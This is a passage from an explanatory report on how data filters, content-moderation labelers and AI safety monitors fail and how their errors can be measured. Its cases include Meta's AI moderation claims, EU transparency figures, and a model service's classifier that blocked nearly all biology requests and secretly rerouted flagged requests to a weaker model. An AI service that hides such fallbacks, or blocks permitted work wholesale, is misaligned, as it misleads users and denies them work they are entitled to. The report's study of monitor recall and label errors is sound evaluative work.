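All four filters removed most of the advantage over guessing. Adding the classifier to both stages spared many harmless documents and raised the score on dangerous biology by only 0.6 points. No filter clearly lowered the general scores, though differences of a point or two could be chance variation between training runs.

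General tests may also be poor at detecting what the filter wrongly removed. The discarded documents included a news report on oil prices that mentioned Covid, an encyclopedia article about a canceled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. Losing thousands of pages on the pandemic's economic effects would hardly change a model's score on tests of common sense or reading comprehension. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters "likely have high false-positive rates".

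The filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge even after 10,000 steps of further training on the kind of text the filter had removed, but they could use dangerous information if someone included it in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise facts, which appear in few documents, than for general tendencies such as toxicity. Earlier models trained on text filtered for toxicity were not consistently harder to misuse. The biology filter's success is therefore weak evidence that a filter based on a broad label such as "harmful" would work.

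### Removing words instead of documents

A document-level filter must either discard a whole article on farming because of one paragraph about food poisoning or keep the article with that paragraph in it. Rathi and Radford tested filtering individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it from the training text while preserving biology.

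To label individual tokens, the researchers first used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which respond to recognizable topics. They found 600 features related to medicine and marked a token as medical if at least two of them responded strongly. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated at least one of these features, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not only the last word. Finally, they trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million labeled tokens, which could process the whole collection with little compute.

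On web text, this token classifier had an F1 of 0.894, compared with 0.941 for a classifier of whole documents. The two scores measure different tasks, but a developer choosing by F1 would have picked the document classifier. When Rathi and Radford trained models on text with between 3% and 50% of tokens removed, token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did, for the same loss of medical ability.

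The difference between the two filters was large for the biggest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. Training on unfiltered text could match the token-filtered model's performance on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computation, and the document-filtered model's with about 1/30. Models trained with either filter scored near chance on two medical exams, so anyone looking only at the exam scores would have missed much of this difference.

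Token filtering also made it easier to teach a model when to refuse. After training to decline medical questions, the model whose training data had medical tokens removed declined them about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Wrong labels made the filters less effective. Rathi and Radford found that lowering the threshold could make up for this, even with poor classifiers, if the model was trained with enough computation. They also found that token classifiers could improve on weak training labels, while document classifiers could not. This has not been tested for dangerous knowledge in much larger models.

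Even a perfectly accurate topic label may not identify the right text to remove. A passage can mention medicine without improving a model's medical ability, and text on other subjects can improve it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier measures a token's topic as a proxy for its influence on the model.

### When "0% unsafe" depends on the labeler

Running a classifier again on a collection it has already filtered won't reveal the items it missed. To test how far such labels can be trusted, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained image generators on collections with different shares of unsafe images. They used a model called LlavaGuard to label 7.94 million images, and it flagged 1.2% of them. They removed or duplicated the flagged images to produce the other shares. They then gave each generator 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to elicit unsafe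 images.

| Unsafe share of training images, according to LlavaGuard | Unsafe share of generated images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5.0% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The "0%" collection contained no images that LlavaGuard considered unsafe. However, at least one of four classifiers, including LlavaGuard, flagged 14.7% of the original images, so at least one of the other three would have flagged about one in seven images in the "0%" collection. Many of those flags may be false alarms, since only 1.0% of the images that passed the filter were flagged by a majority of the other classifiers. That 1.0% would still be about 78,000 images, compared with the 96,000 that LlavaGuard had flagged.

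To test whether missed images explained the result, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model only on images that none of the four classifiers had flagged. Its unsafe share was 13.6%, down from 16.6%. Training images that all four classifiers missed could account for some of the remaining unsafe output, but the researchers attribute most of it to other parts of the system. For example, the generator used a separate model, with its own training data, to interpret prompts. Replacing that model with one trained for safety reduced the unsafe share from 16.6% to 9.6%.

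Ordinary use would not have revealed these differences, because every generator produced about 1% unsafe images when given harmless prompts. Later training can also undo the benefit of a filter. When the researchers trained the "0%" model further on a small collection of entirely safe photographs, its share of unsafe images rose by 8.7 percentage points.

### Dialects, rare languages and "quality"

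Researchers had already found that errors in language and quality filters can fall heavily on particular groups. In 2020, Isaac Caswell and colleagues at Google trained classifiers to recognize up to 1,629 languages. The classifiers did well on prepared tests, but when the researchers used them to collect web pages, only about 5% of the text for many of the rarer languages was in the right language.

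The base rate explains much of this. Suppose 100 of the million posts are in a rare language, and a classifier labels 95 of them correctly but also gives that label to 0.2% of the other posts. About 2,100 posts get the label, and only 4.5% of them are in the language.

Other filters discard text from groups the data should include. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a collection of web text whose developers had dropped every page containing a word from a list of banned words. This filter removed about 42% of documents classified as African American English, compared with about 6% of those classified as White American English. A model classified the dialects, so these percentages also depend on automated labels.

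In 2022, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues reconstructed the quality filter used for the language model GPT-3 and applied it to articles from US high school newspapers. The filter gave higher ratings to articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Its ratings did not correspond to factual accuracy or literary acclaim. The study compared places rather than dialects, but it shows that a label such as "high quality" can reflect who wrote a text.

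An overall error rate can hide this kind of loss. Suppose 20,000 of the platform's 990,000 harmless posts are in a minority dialect, and the labeler wrongly flags 40% of them. If it flags 4.3% of the other harmless posts, its overall false alarm rate is still 5%. But the dialect's share of the training text falls from 2.0% to 1.3%. If the text then had to pass a language filter and a quality filter, and each independently removed 40% of the dialect posts that reached it, only 22% of the original 20,000 would remain.

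In a recent study, O'Brien and colleagues used a classifier trained only on English text, and they suspect this is why it wrongly flagged some translation exercises. For example, it discarded a set of French translations that included a sentence about drought monitoring.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) examines classifiers trained to distinguish a high-quality collection from ordinary web text. Filtering with them improved models' test scores. The classifiers mainly favored pages unlike most of the low-quality text, and the improvement did not come from the selected pages resembling the high-quality collection more closely. In some experiments, models trained on the filtered pages did better than models trained on the high-quality collection. A page can therefore get a low score for resembling ordinary web text, regardless of the quality of its content.

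A quality filter can also raise test scores by selecting documents that contain the test questions. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of English and French language models, compares how four quality classifiers rank such documents for public tests. It concludes that one widely used classifier, DCLM, would increase the share of leaked test questions in the training text. Developers might then attribute any rise in scores to better text, when the model had scored higher because it had seen the questions.

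### Testing a filter on small models

Training small models on differently filtered text is the most direct affordable way to check what a filter does. It is useful to train at least four models, each on a different version of the text: unfiltered, filtered, cut at random by the same amount as the filter removed, and filtered with corrected or stricter labels. Comparing the filtered version with the random one separates the effect of the filter's choices from the effect of having less text. Comparing it with the corrected one shows whether the labeling errors matter.

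The versions should otherwise be as similar as possible. Minder and colleagues gave their filtered and untreated models the same documents in the same order, and masked the loss on flagged documents only for the filtered model. Repeating a run with a different random starting point shows how much results can vary by chance. When Friedrich and colleagues did this, the results for three of their collections changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points.

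*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* reports that small models can accurately estimate a dataset's quality, according to a measure based on how training progresses. But they can miss effects that appear only in larger models. On a test of moral dilemmas, adding comments throughout training reduced risky choices by 18.2 points in Minder and colleagues' larger model but only 2.2 points in their smaller one. The larger model had also trained on five times as much text, so its size may not be the only reason for the difference.

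Very small models may not be able to answer exam questions even when trained on unfiltered data. Rathi and Radford therefore measured how well their smaller models predicted medical and biological text, and used exams only for the largest ones.

The tests need checking too. Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 review 12,130 labels that an older model had assigned in the test of moral dilemmas. It rated 42.8% correct, 40.4% borderline and 16.8% wrong. In this case, excluding the doubtful labels did not change the models' ranking.

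### A checklist for accepting a filter

Before using a filter on a full training run, a team should be able to complete these steps:

1. Write down what the filter should remove, what similar material it should keep, and what results would lead the team to reject it.
2. Choose the classifier using human labels on text from the collection itself. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how the developers of the Apertus language models had volunteers label a representative sample, then compared several classifiers on it before labeling the full dataset.
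3. Check a random sample of kept documents as well as removed ones. If the filter has several stages, include documents that the first stage passed.
4. Calculate the share removed for each source, language, dialect and major topic, and read some of the removed documents from each. When O'Brien and colleagues did this by source, they found that most of the documents removed from one collection of questions and answers were probably false alarms.
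5. Count copies as well as distinct documents, and make sure that a corrected label reaches every copy.
6. Compare dropping the flagged documents with less destructive treatments, such as adding comments or removing only some of the words.
7. Have a different classifier, and people if possible, check the filtered collection before describing it as clean.
8. Train small models on the differently filtered versions. Test them on the unwanted material, on similar useful material and on text from groups that the filter affects most.
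9. Search the filtered text for leaked test questions before accepting a higher score as an improvement.
10. Store the removed documents' identifiers and scores with the filter's provenance record, so that the team can restore wrongly removed text for the next model.

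## Checking labels that remove posts or reroute AI requests

People notice when a platform suspends their account or an AI service refuses their request, and some complain. These complaints are easily collected evidence about a labeler, but they come only from people who know what happened and have a way to contest it. The author of a web page, for example, never learns that a filter dropped it from a company's training text.

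### Meta's move to AI enforcement

Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would use new AI systems for more of its rule enforcement on Facebook and Instagram and rely less on outside contractors. It promised to deploy the systems only once they consistently did better than its existing methods. In an early test, the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with an error rate more than 60% lower. Meta said people would still play a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

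Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, cites the *Financial Times* as reporting that by June language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests. Meta was reportedly aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. Several disputes arose that autumn, during election campaigns.

On October 17, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. A Meta vice president first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and that automated protections had wrongly acted against the account. Meta also blamed automation for taking down the page of a Senate candidate in Florida.

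In Brazil, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused Meta of restricting some of his posts and favoring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. The electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors varied by candidate, which undermined that explanation. Bolsonaro's campaign later said that Meta had treated it unfairly too.

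It is hard to tell which labeler was at fault in these cases. The system that suspended No Kings was apparently checking for suspicious activity, so it may never have evaluated the coalition's posts. One Brazilian complaint was about automatic translation, which had turned "future prisoner" into "future president" in comments about Bolsonaro. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* investigation of five bans, all of which Meta attributed to its older tools. A provenance record for each decision would show whether the new language models had made it.

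*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarizes what some employees told *The Guardian* about the new AI models. They said the models had trouble with nuance, especially outside English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. Some moderation teams had lost about half their staff, and users found it harder to reach anyone who could help.

*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. However, the group can count only the takedowns it learns about, and the totals don't show how many were mistakes.

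### Testing "13% fewer mistakes"

Dupré quotes Meta as replying to its critics that its new systems "make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans" when enforcing its rules and find 10% more violations. If human reviewers removed 1,000 posts from a test set, 900 rightly and 100 wrongly, then on the simplest reading the AI would remove 990 rightly and 87 wrongly, and precision would rise from 90% to 91.9%. The claim would mean something different if "mistakes" also included violations that reviewers leave up, so a test has to define "mistakes" first.

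Both the AI and the human reviewers would then have to judge the same posts without seeing each other's decisions. An auditor could check the simple reading by giving reference labels only to posts that at least one of them removed. This could confirm the figure of 10% more violations, but it wouldn't show how many violations both missed. For example, if the AI found 990 violations, that would be 90% of the total in a test set containing 1,100 but only 10% in one containing 9,900.

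Someone other than Meta's reviewers has to supply the reference labels. If Meta treated its reviewers' decisions as correct, no model could appear to make fewer mistakes than they did. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the models learned from human reviewers' past decisions, so they may also have learned some of the reviewers' mistakes. Auditors with the same training as the reviewers could overlook those mistakes.

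The standard behind the reference labels must stay fixed as well. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows measured adult nudity on Instagram rising from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter, but Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organized their work. The company also plans to use AI for this kind of measurement. If the measuring model resembles the enforcing one, it may miss that model's errors.

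The employees' concerns could be valid even if the AI makes fewer mistakes on average. Suppose 90% of the human reviewers' mistakes are in widely used languages. If the AI makes 20% fewer mistakes in those languages but 50% more in all the others, its total is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87 times the human total, or exactly 13% fewer mistakes. The test therefore needs separate results for each language and type of violation.

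The results also need a date and a model version. Meta gave the same two percentages in July and November, attributing them in November to "the latest tests". Meanwhile, according to The Decoder, it had told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, so the percentages alone don't show which model they came from.

Even if the claim is true, the number of wrongful removals could rise. If cheaper reviews let Meta examine 20% more posts of the same kind, it would make about 4% more mistakes in total, even with 13% fewer mistakes per post.

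### What Meta's published precision covers

Meta already publishes some error figures for most of its enforcement actions, but they don't separate the new models from older tools and human reviewers. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision as about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so about one in eleven of the Facebook removals covered was wrong.

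Meta's precision figures come from people labeling samples of content that Meta has acted against. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people may label an item, with a third to settle disagreements. The samples contain nothing that Meta left up, so they can't reveal violations it missed.

Meta also reported that in one quarter of 2025 it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted. This sounds much better than the previous figure but doesn't conflict with it, because it compares mistakes with everything posted, most of which Meta never considered removing. A rate of 0.1% would still mean 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion items.

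Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains how the company estimates wrongful removals. Meta measures precision separately for each type of violation and multiplies the error rate by the number of removals. If it removed 100 million items as spam with 99% precision and 5 million for violence with 80% precision, each category would contain a million mistakes. Overall precision would be 98.1%, and applying that figure to the violence category would suggest only about 95,000 mistakes there. When Meta has too few samples for a category, it uses the precision of a broader group, which could distort the estimate in the same way.

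The number of mistakes can also fall because a company enforces less. Social Media Today made this point about Meta's figures for late 2025, when the company was removing far less content than before.

### Error rates in European transparency reports

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is. According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, the first reports in a common format covered July to December 2025 and were due at the end of February 2026. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from eight of the largest platforms.

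The regulation calls for accuracy, precision and recall but doesn't specify what data platforms must use. According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, a platform can count how many decisions still stand after complaints, have people review a sample, or just describe its accuracy in words. The platform must explain its method, but the resulting numbers may not be comparable.

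The three percentages contain a clue to what each platform measured. If they follow the usual definitions and describe the same items, they determine how many of those items were violations:

share of violations = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

The last column of the table applies this formula. The other figures are the platforms' own.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
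|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | At most 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | At most 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |

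A random sample of TikTok videos would not consist of 96% violations, so the company must have measured something other than a random sample. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* quotes TikTok's report as saying that automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and that 97.6% of those decisions later proved accurate. These figures match TikTok's recall and precision, so its "recall" seems to be the share of known violations handled by software rather than staff.

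That figure leaves out violations that nobody finds. On the imaginary platform, the labeler catches 9,000 harmful posts and misses 1,000. Recall by TikTok's apparent definition would be 93.75% (9,000 / 9,600) if moderators later found 600 of the missed posts, and 100% if they found none.

Facebook's 52% is lower but may be more informative. The implied share of at most 1% is closer to what one would expect of ordinary posts, so Facebook's calculation probably includes violations that its automated systems missed. Facebook's accuracy still rounds to 100% because violations are so rare.

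YouTube's figures for users' content look strange but are consistent with one another. They imply that in a million items, about 10,800 of them violations, its software would correctly remove 16 and wrongly remove 3. That would mean the software misses nearly every violation, but YouTube may have used a very narrow definition of an automated removal here and a different one for ads.

Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy figures can't all describe the same items. Its precision and recall imply that at most about 10% of decisions were wrong, but its 84% accuracy means that 16% were. The mismatch may come from averaging results across countries, since Snapchat reported them by country even though the rules require reporting by language.

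Outsiders can't easily answer these questions using the EU's public database of moderation decisions. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as not automated, although it made them almost instantly. YouTube reported about 30 million actions that it took on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, but the database contained about 170,000.

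### Why appeals are a biased measure of error

Suppose the imaginary platform removes all 58,500 flagged posts. It receives appeals for one in ten of the 49,500 harmless posts and grants 60% of those appeals. It therefore restores 2,970 posts, or 5.1% of its removals. If it defined accuracy as the share of removals it did not reverse, it would report 94.9%, even though only 15.4% of the removals were correct. Granting half as many appeals would raise the reported accuracy to 97.5% without preventing any wrongful removals.

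The share of appeals that succeed can instead overstate how often removals are wrong. For example, a platform might remove 10,000 posts, 200 of them wrongly. If half of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, along with 2% of the others, and the platform decides every case correctly, it grants 100 of 296 appeals, or 34%, although only 2% of its removals were wrong.

People can appeal only if the platform lets them. Constantin describes a couple whose English-teaching business had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged their accounts for deletion. Meta denied their appeal a week later and told them they could not request another review. TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman’s ‘digital memories’* reports that Meta's AI closed a user's case without letting her appeal. If these were errors, a count of successful appeals would miss both.

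An appeal can also fail because the second reviewer repeats the first one's mistake. Discord's employees looked at the pictures and cleared the wrongly banned users, but a language model that reviews another model's decisions may make the same errors.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that successful appeals still give a minimum for the number of wrong removals. Suppose a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, then removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. By its own judgment, at least 4.7% were wrong, regardless of who chose to appeal, so it has broken its promise. This conclusion holds unless more than 36% of the reversals had some other reason, such as new evidence or a wish to keep a customer happy. There is also no need to wait for late appeals, because the first 30,001 reversals are enough to show that the platform exceeded its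 limit.

This reasoning holds only if every reversal belongs to one of the million removals and the second review applies the same rules to the same evidence. Including reversals from earlier months or other kinds of enforcement can make it look as if the limit was broken when it wasn't. Agarwal and colleagues consider this the most likely explanation for an apparent violation, so an auditor should check for it first.

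A low number of reversals on appeal doesn't show that a labeler is accurate. If users could appeal only 2% of removals, no more than 2% of removals could be reversed, however bad the labeler was. Reversal counts also miss more of the errors affecting groups that appeal less often. If speakers of one language appeal a tenth of wrongful removals and speakers of another appeal a fiftieth, the first group will get five times as many posts restored, even if the labeler wrongly removes the same number of posts from each group.

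The check also needs a target that the platform set beforehand and didn't calculate from appeals. The Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to set one.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden fallback

Users can't appeal a decision they don't know about. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, disclosed that the service would downgrade some requests about advanced AI development without telling users when it happened.

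Someone who received a weaker answer might have blamed Fable 5 or their own question. They would then have had no reason to report a false alarm, so a lack of complaints would not have shown that false alarms were rare.

AI researchers objected, and Anthropic changed the policy the day after the release. It said flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and software using the model through Anthropic's programming interface (API) would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic apologized for having "made the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction, citing its ban on using the model to build competing AI systems and the risk of helping foreign adversaries. Making the fallback visible let users notice and report false alarms, but didn't reduce them.

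Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. It judged that the model could help someone develop a biological weapon in ways no other source could, and that failing to block a dangerous request could be catastrophic. Refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

The company also says harmful and beneficial requests in biology are often hard to tell apart. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

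This is an extreme case of the rule that sets a threshold by how bad each kind of error is. If missing a dangerous request is 1,000 times as bad as a needless fallback, the service should switch models whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 1,001. Nearly all flags could then be false alarms even if the threshold is right. The rule doesn't justify avoidable false alarms, though, because a classifier that better separates dangerous requests from safe ones can reduce them without missing more dangerous requests.

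To improve its classifier that summer, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define which requests are dangerous, describing harmless uses in more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. The August 7 update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, mainly benefiting people with everyday questions about health or education. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

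### From a safety flag to a ranking

The flags also affected the ranking of AI models, which the safeguards were never meant to inform. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how independent testers dealt with flagged questions before Anthropic temporarily withdrew the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answered flagged questions. Through the API, the service refused them, and testers could either have Opus 4.8 retry the question or count the refusal as a failure.

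Vals AI, a company that tests models, calculated both versions for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| How Vals AI treated refusals | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 answered instead | 93.18% | 2nd |
| Counted as failures | 55.56% | 94th |

The first score describes what a customer gets with the fallback turned on, and the second describes what they get without it. Neither measures Fable 5's own knowledge. If both scores come from the same run, Opus 4.8 must have answered at least 37.62% of the questions, because that is the difference between the scores. Fable 5 would then have been right on at least 89% of the questions it answered itself.

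The effect almost disappears in a broad average. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A company choosing a model for general office work could ignore that difference, but a biology department would still need to take refusals into account.

Another tester, Artificial Analysis, ranked Fable 5 first on its index with a score of 64.9, although Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% when the service switched to Opus 4.8. The tasks in the two groups may have differed in difficulty, so we can't attribute the gap to the switch alone.

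Testers could miss these switches because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded them as a separate event in a log, not in the answer. A script that collected only the answers would have attributed Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5. The safety label would then have an undisclosed effect on any model ranking based on those answers, and on everyone who used the ranking to choose a model. Storing the name of the responding model with every answer would prevent this.

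A fair report of such a test would give the date, the share of questions that triggered a flag, and the scores with and without the fallback. The date matters because fewer biology questions should trigger a flag after the August update, so the June scores no longer describe the service.

### The Codex reports and account restrictions

A similar problem affected OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, in February 2026. In a forum post titled *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a paying user wrote that the model had suddenly become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 listed as the model in the February 12 response.

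A week earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) had warned that classifiers used to detect suspicious cybersecurity activity might affect legitimate developers while the company was still adjusting them. The user suspected these checks were the cause and reported that the problem returned even after identity verification. The log supports the claim that a different model answered but doesn't show why. One user's account also can't establish how many others had the same problem.

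According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may also temporarily revoke access to its most capable cybersecurity models when flagged suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If a customer's software gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI can restrict a single user after a human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may cut off the whole organization. Customers can contact support to request access before the seven-day suspension ends.

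Suppose 1,000 people work at an organization, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly triggering a restriction in a given month. If requests include an identifier for each user, about one person a month loses access. Without identifiers, the same classifier accuracy leads to a 63% chance each month that all 1,000 people lose access, because one error restricts the whole organization.

| What a flag causes | Cost of a false alarm | Does the user find out? |
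|---|---|---|
| Hidden switch to a weaker model | A worse answer, which the user attributes to the better model | Perhaps, from logs |
| Visible switch to a weaker model | A worse answer | Yes |
| Refusal with a reason | No answer | Yes |
| Alarm for a human reviewer | The reviewer's time and the user's privacy | Often not |
| Loss of access | Days without the model, perhaps for a whole organization | Yes |

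### Why flagged cases can't reveal misses

Suppose an AI service receives a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. Its monitor catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, which produces about 1,090 alarms. At five minutes each, reviewers can check all the alarms in about 91 hours. About 8% will be justified, and reviewers can use the false alarms to improve the monitor.

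The reviewers would find the same thing if there had been 1,000 dangerous requests and the monitor had missed 910. The alarms would still contain 90 dangerous requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. Recall would be 9% instead of 90%, but reviewing the alarms wouldn't show this, even if it were done twice or by better reviewers.

Users of a social platform can report some of the posts that a labeler misses. Agarwal and colleagues use these reports to calculate an upper limit on recall. If a platform removes a million posts and later confirms 140,000 reports of violations it had missed, its recall is at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%. The removals must include those from every system that enforces the same rules, or the limit will be too low. Real recall may be far below the limit because users don't see or don't report many violations.

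In a private conversation with an AI service, the only person who sees a dangerous answer is usually the one who asked for it, and that person has no reason to report the monitor's mistake. The company therefore has to look for misses itself.

Random checks require a lot of reading here because misses are so rare. If the monitor missed 10 dangerous requests in the million, reviewers would have to read about 259,000 unflagged requests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Sampling more heavily from requests that a second detector rates as suspicious would reduce the work, as in the audit of unflagged posts described earlier. The company can't draw such a sample afterwards for customers whose requests it agrees not to store.

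Test requests with known answers can measure this more directly, but only for the kinds of request the testers thought to include. Anthropic needed this evidence for its August update, because an 85% drop in fallbacks could mean that the classifier got better at recognizing harmless requests or that it started to miss dangerous ones. The company says it verified that the new classifier would still generally flag harmful requests and research with both beneficial and harmful uses. Its announcement gives no recall figure, so outsiders can't tell how much protection, if any, the change removed.

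## Detecting hidden label failures in operation and repairing their effects

A labeler that did well in its last audit can fail a week later because users have adopted new slang or the hosting company has changed the model. The failure can go unnoticed because a wrong label, unlike many software faults, doesn't cause a crash or an error message. If a harmful post is labeled "harmless", every program that reads the label accepts it as a valid value and keeps running normally.

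Ordinary software tests can miss such failures for the same reason. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a system built on language models that passed 4,286 tests and 827 other checks during most of its silent failures. A person looking at the product as a user would found more failures than any other method. The developers then set aside half an hour a week for this, with no coding allowed, and it kept finding more than the automated checks. The comparison somewhat understates what the tests catch, because the collection consists largely of failures they had missed.

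### Why wrong labels stay hidden

An automated labeler can hide its own errors when its labels determine what people see. A reporter can't complain about a good lead that the rating tool never showed. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes focus groups with 37 practitioners, and teams in several sessions reported this problem. For example, recommending one item hides how the user would have responded to another. A newsroom could check for such errors by showing the reporter a few randomly chosen low-rated leads each day.

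Sometimes the missing cases are the most important ones. Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed someone who works with car crash data. The most severe crashes destroy the recording equipment, so a team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack the ones that, by this person's estimate, make up 95% of fatal accidents.

Totals can also stay the same while the errors behind them change. The table shows three months on the imaginary platform, each with a million posts.

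| | Normal month | Faulty update | New slang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Harmful posts flagged | 9,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 49,500 | 55,500 | 49,500 |
| Flagged share | 5.85% | 5.85% | 5.85% |
| Precision | 15.4% | 5.1% | 15.4% |
| Recall | 90% | 30% | 30% |

After the faulty update, the labeler misses 7,000 harmful posts instead of 1,000, but the total stays at 58,500 flags because its false alarm rate rises from 5% to 5.6%. Moderators who read the flagged posts might notice that fewer are harmful. In the month with new slang, they would notice no change, because all the additional harmful posts go unflagged.

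A platform may even adjust the threshold so that moderators always receive 58,500 flags a month, in which case the flagged share can't change, however bad the labeler gets. Yet teams often rely on figures of this kind. In six of the seven sessions that Leest and colleagues held, teams tracked summary measures of a model's output, such as the share of positive predictions. No other kind of information came up in as many sessions.

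Testing a model on labels from the labeler that trained it also hides errors. If a model exactly copied the imaginary platform's labeler, it would score 100% on that labeler's labels, although more than five in six of its flags would be wrong. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found this circularity in research on toxic language. It reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API, a free Google service that scores text for toxicity. Researchers had used the service to label training data, filter text and grade the resulting models, so a model could score well by repeating mistakes it had learned from Perspective.

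Fallbacks hide failures by returning something plausible, as with Claude Fable 5's original policy of switching to a weaker model without telling users.

### How late people notice

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known study of the late discovery of data problems. The researchers interviewed 53 AI practitioners between May and July 2020, 23 of them in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. They called a data problem a "data cascade" if its effects compounded and caused harm later in a project. They found that 92% of the practitioners had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project.

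The slowest cascades, which could take two or three years, began when a model trained on clean data met messy physical conditions. For example, wind or rain could shift a traffic camera slightly, and the software would stop detecting violations. Practitioners had no direct measure of data quality, so they watched the accuracy of the whole system. Poor documentation also caused problems, which they often discovered by chance while looking through individual examples.

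The percentages come from people describing their own projects, and the researchers recruited them partly through personal contacts, so 92% is not an estimate for AI projects in general. The study also covers many data problems besides wrong labels.

Later research supports the finding about late discovery but doesn't repeat the measurement. From April to June 2026, Gopinath and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organizations, mostly in the car industry. Even in mature development environments, a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. Each team was responsible for its own data source, model or check, but nobody was responsible for the whole chain.

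*Evaluation Blindness* examines 36 public incidents involving AI or other automated systems and classifies 19 as silent, meaning people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The true proportion is uncertain because the collection can't include failures that nobody discovered and is especially likely to include silent failures that ended in court. The paper also distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from those that a known check would have caught if anyone had installed it. It puts most failures involving model drift, evaluation or integration with other software in the second group.

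### Checks to run continuously

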